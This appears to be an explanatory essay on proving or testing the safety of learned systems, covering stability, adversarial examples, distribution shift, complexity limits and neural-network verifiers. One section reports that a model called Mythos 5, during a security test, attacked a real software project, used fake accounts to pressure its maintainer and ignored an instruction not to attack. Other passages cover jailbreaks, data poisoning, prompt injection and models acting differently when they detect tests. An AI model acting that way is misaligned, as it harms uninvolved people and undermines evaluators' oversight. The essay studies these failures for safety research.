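More computing can't make up for too few records unless there are so few possible inputs or outputs that almost all of them can be tried. If the hospital trains on all 10,000 of its records, its chance of certifying stability stays near 5.3% however many runs it pays for. A 50% chance would take about 450,000 records. The hospital could certify stability for a training set of about 200 records, but it doesn't use a set that small. For the developer of a large language model, money is the tighter limit, because one training run may take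 months and the developer can't repeat it 45 times.

The theorem excludes knowledge of the training program, so it does not let an engineer assume, however reasonably, that nobody would write one with a trap for one particular weight. It is also plausible that a few training records could matter a great deal. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that attackers could corrupt a model through its training data more easily than researchers had believed.

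### Algorithms with a proof of stability

The solution is to read the algorithm and prove that it is stable. The proof is short for a nearest-neighbour method that averages the doses of the k most similar patients. Leaving out one of the n records can change a prediction only if that record was among the k nearest, and the chance of that is k/n. With k = 10 and n = 10,000, at least 99.9% of predictions don't change.

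Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of the patient's details by minimizing the average squared error plus a penalty λ‖w‖², where w is the list of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, one unusual record can change the weights a lot if the data don't determine them well. With it, large weights add more to the penalty than fitting one record among n can take off the average error. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that the effect of a single record shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and found similar results for other methods with penalties of this kind.

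Averaging can stabilise an algorithm even if nobody understands how it works. In one version of bagging, developers train many models, each on a random selection of m records out of n, and average their predictions. Each record appears in only a fraction m/n of the possible selections, so removing it affects only that fraction of the average. If a cap and a floor keep every model's dose between 0 and 10 units, removing one record changes the average over all possible selections by at most 10 × m/n units. If each selection contains a hundredth of the records, the change is at most 0.1 units, whatever the algorithm. In practice, developers use only some of the possible selections, which adds a small random error. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the theory to training that involves chance.

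The drawback, as Luo and Barber note, is that each model learns from less data. Bousquet and Elisseeff add that bagging is not guaranteed to make the predictions more accurate. Still, the developers got a proof by changing the system instead of testing it more.

The hospital may not need such a proof. Kim and Barber point out that developers can bound a finished model's average error by testing it on records they kept out of training, without claiming anything about stability. The dose network's 10,000 test records provide such a bound. Algorithmic stability matters when developers have no records to spare for testing, or when they retrain the network every month and want to use last month's results as evidence about this month's network.

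### Small changes to the input

A finished model is robust around a patient x if every nearby patient gets nearly the same output:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε whenever the distance from x to x′ is at most r

A good average on test records doesn't show that a learned system behaves stably. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered the pixels of photographs too slightly for a person to notice, and image classifiers that had correctly labelled the originals mislabelled the altered versions. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled networks with a different structure or different training data, so an attacker could fool a network without having access to it.

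Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy explained part of this in 2014 with simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 150,000 numbers, roughly what a small colour photograph contains, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing one number by 0.01 shifts the score by about 0.0001. If an attacker changes every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, which is why ordinary testing seldom finds these inputs. Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same effect to appear. The dose network has only a few inputs, so small changes have less chance to add up, though its output could still jump sharply.

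For language models, a small change is harder to define. Adding "not" to a question should change the answer even though the edit is tiny, while rewording the whole question may leave the right answer the same. Models do respond to differences that shouldn't matter. In April 2026 AISI reported that the phrasing of a user's input affects sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user. In February 2026 it had described an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safety restrictions across many requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. Jailbreaks can be long and strange, so a model's vulnerability to them isn't a failure of robustness in the narrow sense, but attackers can exploit it in the same way.

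Defences have improved. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. That result covers only the attacks in the benchmark. Only a proof can cover every change to an input within a stated distance, and such proofs are possible for some networks and inputs.

### The same input twice

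Unlike the dose network, most language models can give different outputs for the same input, because they produce text by choosing one word, or part of a word, at a time, partly by chance. The model gives each candidate i a score zᵢ, and the system picks it with probability

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the system picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, it picks that one every time.

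Even then the output can vary. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can change the answer. A typical machine adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to get either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order. A server that handles many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order when the mix of requests changes. The difference is tiny, but if two candidates are almost tied it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice.

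In long tasks the differences accumulate. AISI gave a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of two simulated multi-step cyber-attacks. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it completed one attack in six of its ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three. An evaluator who had tried the harder task only once would probably have reported that the model couldn't do it. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate on the first attack is about 26% to 88%.

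Unwanted behaviour also has to be measured as a rate over many runs, because a single run can't show how often a model behaves that way. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test at AISI. Anthropic later replayed the test many times from one fixed point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays and that three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

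This kind of instability doesn't prevent proof. If the hospital passed a language model's suggestions through the two-line cap, the dose might differ from run to run, but the proof that it never exceeds 10 units would hold for every run.

### New conditions of use

Distribution shift, a change in the mix of inputs a system receives, can change its failure rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose the dose network gives an unsuitable dose to 1% of adults and 20% of children. At a hospital where 5% of patients are children, its failure rate is about 2%. At one where half are children, it is 10.5%. If the developers know the rate for each group and the new mix of patients, they can calculate the new failure rate in advance. They can't do that for a group missing from the test records, or for a change that the patients' details don't reveal, such as a stronger solution in the pump.

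A system may behave differently when its inputs look like a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained code that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions while they lasted. A language model may also behave differently when test scenarios look artificial, even if nobody wrote code to make it do so. The tests then measure how often it fails only in situations that look like tests.

AISI's investigation of the July incident shows how much this can matter. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network, but the model also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a project whose maintainer had no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

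In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (AISI, October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During long tasks, the system periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet access. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the same situation.

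When questioned after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also put an explicit instruction not to attack into the summary, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Anyone who had only questioned the model would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they had described an attack as harmful. For three of those six, the gap between answers and actions was unclear when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

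The seventh, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. However, its reasoning also mentioned more often that its alignment might be being tested, and models that mention this generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement, and they found the same rise in awareness across recent Anthropic models. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be informative. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' behaviour. Both may contribute, and the test can't easily separate them. Running more scenarios like these would give a more precise failure rate in simulations, but the rate in real use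 would remain as uncertain as before.

The trend towards test awareness isn't uniform. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than its predecessors at recognising tests. But Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that a preview of the later Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested less than half as often as Sonnet 4.5 when neither used extended reasoning (12.7% against 26.5%). Both models could still tell tests from real use when asked to. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic says Mythos 5 sometimes does.

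Models also make the opposite mistake. Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated, often on poor grounds. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In other incidents Anthropic investigated, people had told Claude it was in a simulation when it was connected to the real internet, and it misread the signs that the targets were real. Evaluators therefore can't dismiss an attack in a simulation just because the model knew nobody would be hurt, since it might wrongly conclude the same about a real attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test, and AISI is trying to strengthen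 that evidence by making its simulations harder to tell from real use.

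## What makes learned behaviour hard or impossible to prove

If somebody proved that the dose network never exceeds 10 units, the hospital wouldn't need test records to support that claim. People often say that such proofs are impossible for systems that learn, by which they may mean that nobody can state what to prove, that a proof would take too long to find, that there is no general method for finding one, or that the claim can't be proved or disproved from the axioms of mathematics. All four are real difficulties, but they also apply to written programs, and only the time needed to find a proof is a serious obstacle for the dose network.

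### Tasks without a specification

Suppose a car's emergency braking system uses a trained model to detect pedestrians in camera images. A proof that the model is correct needs an exact statement of which images show a pedestrian. The statement must cover people on foot, someone in a wheelchair, and a child hidden behind a parked car except for one arm, but exclude statues and posters. The model receives only pixels, and a person and a life-size photograph of that person can produce the same pixels, so no rule about pixels could give the right answer in both cases.

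*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) observes that in image and speech recognition only data define the right answer. The labelled examples are the nearest thing to a specification, and they don't define what the model should do with images unlike any of them.

A task can be hard to specify because its rules are too long or because people disagree about what the rules should be. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) treat a formal specification as a program that accepts or rejects other programs. They report a conjecture that for many tasks even the shortest such program would exceed a million lines. For content moderation, people also disagree about what a platform should remove.

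Engineers can partly avoid the problem by specifying what the whole car must do, such as stop before it reaches anyone standing in its lane. A car that travels at 50 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 21 metres. The model can therefore miss a pedestrian 100 metres away without breaking the requirement, as long as it detects the person in time to stop. This requirement is easier for the model to meet, but a proof would still have to relate the pixels the model receives to the people actually in the lane.

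A hand-written pedestrian detector would also lack a specification, so the problem comes from the task, not from training. Learned systems often lack one because people use machine learning for tasks they can perform but can't spell out. But the limit of 10 units is equally exact for the network and the two-line program, so a missing specification can't explain why only the program has a proof.

### The cost of checking a network

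Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or outputs 0 if it is negative. If we know which ReLUs are passing their sums on, the network reduces to one weighted sum of the original inputs, and standard methods quickly find its largest value. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

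*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here a proposed solution is an input that violates the property, and a computer can check it by running the network once. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, which is the P versus NP question.

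A standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It consists of a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", each with three parts, and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows how to turn any such list into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. Each clause gets four ReLUs. Three of them each add 1/3 to the output if their part of the clause is true, and the fourth subtracts any excess over 1/3. A clause therefore adds 1/3 if at least one part is true and nothing otherwise. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't help, because rounding them all to the nearer end never lowers the output. With m clauses,

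largest output = (m − u)/3

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any choice leaves false. The output can reach m/3 only if some choice satisfies every clause. Anyone who could quickly decide whether a network's output always stays below a limit could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Showing that a network is safe may be harder than showing that it is unsafe. The details of one patient who would be given an overdose are enough to show that a network is unsafe, but a proof of safety has to rule out an overdose for every possible patient. If a widely held conjecture is true, then in any proof system, some safe networks have no proof of safety short enough to check in polynomial time.

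None of this depends on training. Soltanalian chose the weights by hand, and a programmer could encode the same clauses in a short program without loops. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, and many real ones are easier. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They succeeded because their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search.

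Soltanalian tested mathematically whether the hard cases depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which the randomness of training would destroy. He added random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, to every weight. He used lists of clauses that are either fully satisfiable or always leave at least a tenth of the clauses false. The gap between a safe and an unsafe network then grows with m, and the noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). So, on a standard assumption, no exact method is fast for every starting network when its running time is averaged over the noise. He doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, which remains a question for experiment.

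Proof also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region it computes a single weighted sum. With three inputs, one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs creates at most 166,751 regions, which a computer can check one by one. With ten inputs, there can be about 19 trillion. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. Under the standard assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], this means the running time of any method must include the network's size raised to a power that grows with d. Their further result, that checking region by region is close to the best possible method, relied on a stronger assumption that turned out to be false.

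### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms, found by their AI models, that refute it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

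2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But it eventually grows faster than n^c for any fixed c < 1, such as n^0.99.

Many theorems show that if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm for a certain problem can be faster than a certain bound. These theorems are still valid, but because the hypothesis is false, they no longer give any reason to believe the bounds. One of them is Froese and colleagues' result about checking region by region. A much faster method may exist, though the refutation doesn't supply one. The refutation doesn't affect Froese and colleagues' proofs of NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness, which never used the hypothesis.

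Researchers have proposed replacements for the failed conjecture. Brunner and colleagues return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only algorithms whose exponent is n raised to a fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. Many of the old bounds survive under it with slightly smaller exponents. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers others from the assumption in his title. He also describes Stefan Szeider's proposal to assume that a particular graph problem is hard. This would restore the result about checking region by region, since it implies the bound that Froese and colleagues' argument depends on. But the result would then rest on a new conjecture, a few weeks after the previous one failed.

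The refutation doesn't affect the NP-completeness of network verification, which Katz and colleagues proved without assuming the hypothesis. P versus NP also remains open, because the new algorithms don't run in polynomial time.

In practice, nothing has changed yet for people who verify networks. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this kind gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with about 1,800 digits. Applying one to a trained network would also require translating the network's arithmetic into true-or-false variables, far more of them than the network has ReLUs. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, calls the refutation "still a theoretical result" but thinks it opens the way to much more efficient computing.

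### Undecidable programs and finite networks

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "the output never exceeds 10". Suppose a tool could decide whether any program has that property. For any program Q, a programmer could write a new program that runs Q and then returns 11. The new program's output exceeds 10 exactly when Q finishes, so the tool could also decide whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would finish and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

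The theorem is therefore about written programs in the first place, and it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the dose cap or seL4.

The dose network is easier to check, in principle, than programs in general, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. Its inputs are numbers of limited precision, so there are finitely many possible inputs, and a computer could in principle try them all. If a patient's details consist of three 16-bit numbers, there are 2⁴⁸ possible patients, and a computer that tests a billion a second would finish in just over three days. With 32-bit numbers it would need about 2.5 trillion years. For a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, the number of possible inputs has more than four million digits.

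Undecidability therefore can't explain why the network lacks a proof. Exhaustive checking is possible in principle, but a check that would take trillions of years gives the hospital no evidence about its network. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues against treating the efficiency of a computation as a minor practical matter once we know that it is possible.

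Rice's theorem can apply to a language model that runs in a loop and can use unlimited storage, because the combination is more like a general program. The theorem then applies because of the loop and the storage, and would apply equally if a person had written the model's responses as rules. Real computers have limited memory, so even for written programs the theorem strictly applies only to an idealised machine.

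### High complexity and compliance

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, but a million random bits almost certainly have a complexity of about a million. In Hasan's model, x records one interaction with an AI system, including the input, the output and the policy, and P(x) means that the output complied with the policy. His theorem is that, for any sound formal system and all large enough n, no statement of the form

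P(x) and K(x) > n

has a proof in that system.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the system can prove such statements for n equal to a million. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the x it mentions. If the search program is 10,000 bits long, it needs only about 20 more to store the number one million. It would then print x from about 10,020 bits, although x supposedly needs more than a million.

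The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that compliance is unprovable. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that K(x) > n has no proof for large n, so the conjunction of K(x) > n with any other claim has no proof either. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case of high complexity doesn't follow. Suppose x contains a patient record with a million random bits, a dose of 5 units, and the policy that doses must not exceed 10. A verifier can prove compliance by comparing 5 with 10, whether or not anyone can prove that the record is complex. More generally, if a program can check each case against the policy, the steps of that check are a proof of compliance for every compliant case.

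Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. That may be good engineering, but his conclusion wouldn't support it. If a compliant output had no proof in the system, nobody could attach one. His argument also applies equally to the outputs of trained models and written programs, so it can't explain a difference between them.

### Questions the axioms leave open

*Learnability Can Be Undecidable*, published in 2019 by Shai Ben-David and four colleagues, describes a learning problem that the standard axioms of set theory can't settle. A website's visitors come from an unknown population with finitely many kinds of visitor, each represented by a real number between 0 and 1. After seeing a sample, a learner must choose a finite set of numbers that will include nearly all future visitors. The paper proves that whether any learner can do this reliably depends on how large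 the infinite set of real numbers is. If the continuum hypothesis is true, meaning that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, a successful learner exists. The axioms, if they are consistent, allow this, but they also allow the set of real numbers to be so large that no successful learner exists.

The result has almost no bearing on ordinary models. A computer that stores each visitor as a 32-bit number can distinguish only about 4 billion kinds, so the learner can succeed by choosing them all. The theorem also allows a learner to be any mathematical function, including those no computer can run. And the theorem is about whether a learning method exists, whereas the hospital wants to know whether a finished network's output stays below 10.

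Written programs can also have properties that the axioms of set theory don't settle. For example, a dose program could accept a whole number of any size and read it as the code for a possible proof. It would return 11 units if the proof derives a contradiction from the axioms, and 5 otherwise. If the axioms are consistent, the program never exceeds the limit of 10 units. But Gödel showed that the axioms, if consistent, can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the program stays within the limit.

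### Programs written to be proved

Some written programs have proofs mainly because people designed them to be provable. Klein and colleagues, for example, kept most of seL4 free of interruptions so that the proof didn't have to consider one after every instruction. They also avoided features of C that are awkward to reason about, such as "goto". El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that modern programming languages let programmers write parts of a specification into the code as types, and the compiler then proves that the code conforms to them.

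A program can have as many cases as a network and still be easy to prove. A sequence of 300 "if" statements may have 2³⁰⁰ paths through it, as many as the on/off combinations of 300 ReLUs. But suppose the programmer wrote each statement so that if the dose is at most 10 before it, the dose is also at most 10 after it. With this invariant, the proof needs only 300 short arguments with two cases each, rather than a separate argument for every path. The programmer knew the invariant while writing the code. In a trained network, nobody chose what each ReLU's output should mean, so a verifier has to find useful conditions that hold between the layers, and there may not be any simple ones.

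Training doesn't favour such conditions, because its aim is a low average error. György and colleagues contrast this with exact learning, which aims to make the worst error small. If ℓ(x, θ) is the error on input x with parameters θ, the two aims are to minimise

average of ℓ(x, θ) over the inputs that usually arise

and

largest value of ℓ(x, θ) over every possible input

The network described earlier gives 40 units to one patient in 100 million. If that patient needs 5, the squared error is 1,225, but it adds only about 0.00001 to the average. If the training records include no such patient, it adds nothing to the average error that training reduces.

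A network may fail to learn a rule that it can represent. György and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained networks on simple reasoning problems. Some networks solved every new problem of the kind they had trained on, but did no better than chance when the mix of problems changed. There were parameters that would have made the networks follow the rule, but training had found others that fitted the examples equally well.

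Even a network that never exceeds 10 units may be hard to prove safe. Suppose its last step calculates a dose z. The developers could add one more ReLU and output

10 − ReLU(10 − z)

This equals z if z is at most 10, and equals 10 otherwise. The proof that it never exceeds 10 takes one line, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. If the original network never exceeded 10 either, the two versions give every patient the same dose and have the same training error, so no test could distinguish them. The second version is easy to prove because of how the developers built it.

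Writing a program by hand doesn't guarantee a structure like this. A few lines of code can apply the Collatz rule to a number until it reaches 1, but proving that the program always finishes means proving the Collatz conjecture. Developers can build a limit into a network, or add a training penalty that favours networks a verifier can handle, but they have to know which property they want to prove before they design or train the network.

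## What can be proved about a trained network

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a forbidden output, and tries to determine whether any input in the region produces that output. The property to prove has the form

if x is in D, then f(x) is in S

where f is the network, D is the input region and S is the set of allowed outputs. For the dose network, S contains every dose up to 10 units. D could contain every age from 0 to 110, every weight from 0.3 to 500 kilograms and every blood result the laboratory can report. It would then include premature babies and weights entered in pounds, even if no test record resembles them.

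The verifier refutes the property if it finds a counterexample, here a patient who would get more than 10 units, and proves it if it shows that none exists. It may also run out of time before doing either. Researchers call a proved statement about one trained model a certificate. If the hospital retrains the network, it needs a new certificate.

For an image classifier, the region is usually a small box around a single picture, x₀, containing every picture in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, call the network locally robust there if the label it gives x₀ has the highest score for every picture in the box. A picture in the box that violates this condition is a counterexample, also called an adversarial example.

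### Bounds for a small network

Consider a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The property to prove is that y is at most 0.6. Bound propagation calculates limits for each quantity in the network, layer by layer, from the limits on the input. Its simplest form keeps only a lowest and a highest value, as abstract interpretation did for the dose cap:

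- ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1.
- x − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) is between 0 and 0.5.
- y is therefore between 0 − 0.5 and 1 − 0, or −0.5 and 1.

These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the property. For y to equal 1, x would have to be 1 in the first ReLU and at most 0.5 in the second. The intervals don't record that both ReLUs have the same input.

Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 solves this. If x is at most 0.5, the second ReLU outputs 0, so y = x, which is between 0 and 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, both ReLUs output their inputs unchanged, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 0.5, which proves the property.

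The split works because the calculation also keeps the terms in x. A verifier that used only intervals would still get a bound of 1 on the upper half. Its bound for a piece of width w is 0.5 + w, so it would have to cut that half into five pieces, making six with the lower half. Cutting each input of a five-input network into six pieces would produce 7,776 boxes, and an image has thousands of inputs.

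A verifier can also keep the terms in x without splitting, by replacing an undecided ReLU with two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, then for any slope α from 0 to 1

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the small network, the lower line gives y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5). With α = 0, this shows only that y is at most 1. With α = 0.5 the limit is 0.75, and with α = 1 it is 0.5, which proves the property without any split. Modern verifiers use gradients to search for good slopes, much as training does for parameters. But in a larger network, each slope has to work for the whole region, and loose bounds in one layer make the next layer's bounds even looser. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

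### Branch-and-bound

The best verifiers use branch-and-bound, which combines bounds with splitting. The verifier first calculates bounds for the whole region and the margin, which is the distance between the worst possible output and the limit. If the margin is positive, the property is proved for that region. If it is negative, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, creates one subproblem in which its input is positive and another in which it is negative, and calculates new bounds for each. The proof is complete when every subproblem has a positive margin.

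In the small network, the line with α = 0 gives a margin of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. After the split, each half has a margin of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the verifier can stop.

Once the verifier has decided whether each ReLU is on or off, only a weighted sum remains and the bounds are exact. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks given unlimited time, but it may need up to 2ⁿ subproblems for n ReLUs. It usually needs far fewer, because one good bound can settle many combinations at once. Ren and colleagues found that the margin rarely falls as splitting continues. Their verifier therefore makes several splits at a time and goes back if it has made too many, which reduced average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems.

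Verifiers also look for counterexamples directly. They start from an input in the region and repeatedly shift it in the direction that brings the output closer to the forbidden values. Training uses the same arithmetic to change the parameters instead of the input.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues' Reluplex, published in 2017, was one of the first complete verifiers to work on networks of practical interest. It extended the simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Their study used 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots how to turn. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores each of five instructions. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score. One property requires that the score for "clear of conflict"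 stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. Verifying a dose network with a few inputs and a few hundred ReLUs is a similar problem, so the hospital could reasonably expect a definite answer about the 10-unit limit for every patient in the region.

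The competition's main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations. The table gives its results on six sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
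| Photographs in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Every problem for the largest network, VGGNet-16, was settled, while some for the small transformers were not, partly because some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only a single pixel change. The share of problems settled also depends on how they were chosen. The transformer set excluded cases that a simple method could prove and cases where an attack quickly found a counterexample. The 94% therefore measures progress on a shared set of problems, and is weak evidence of how often a verifier would succeed on a network outside that set.

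A simple tool in the competition, which searched for counterexamples and calculated bounds but never split, settled 1,551 problems. The difference between that and 3,164 gives a rough idea of how much splitting and careful engineering add. Another benchmark consisted of 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four tools answered all of them correctly, so NP-completeness doesn't prevent verifiers from solving problems of that size.

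A verdict of "proved" usually rests on trust in the verifier, because most of these tools don't produce a proof that a small kernel could check. A refutation is easier to confirm, so when two tools disagreed, the organisers accepted the refutation only if its counterexample worked. But if every tool wrongly reported a proof, there would be no disagreement to trigger this check. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. The people who proposed that benchmark warn that it may not expose unsound tools, because they had removed most of the problems with counterexamples, so the winner's figure is safer.

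The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. As verifiers become this easy to write, checkable proofs become more valuable, and the organisers hope to require them eventually.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which rely on an operation called attention. For each word or image patch, the network scores the others, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. The weights come from the same exponential formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities.

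Simple interval bounds work badly for attention. Suppose attention averages two quantities that both equal 1, and each score can be anything from −1 to 1. The average is always 1, but each weight can range from about 0.12 to 0.88. Bounding each weight separately ignores the fact that the weights add up to 1, so the resulting bounds on the average are 0.24 and 1.76. Splitting on ReLUs doesn't solve this, because attention is still nonlinear after the verifier has decided every ReLU. Several recent papers, including *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), pursue better bounds for this step.

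The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and labelled about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The problems allowed each pixel to change by at most one brightness level out of 255. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) says that networks with more than a few million neurons are still a challenge for verifiers, while large language models have billions of parameters.

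Language also makes the input region harder to describe. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a property that must hold for every text up to a certain length. A verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of length ten. A verifier that reads the parameters could in principle do better, but it would still need a compact description of the texts, such as a set of grammatical patterns.

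For the sentence classifiers in the competition, the researchers avoided this difficulty by verifying only a small part of a larger system. A language model, which remains unverified, first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A network with 128 ReLUs then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists, and checked whether the network gives the right answer throughout the box. A proof covers every rewording whose numbers fall in the box, but a user's wording may fall outside it. A counterexample may also be a list of numbers that no sentence produces.

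### Randomised smoothing

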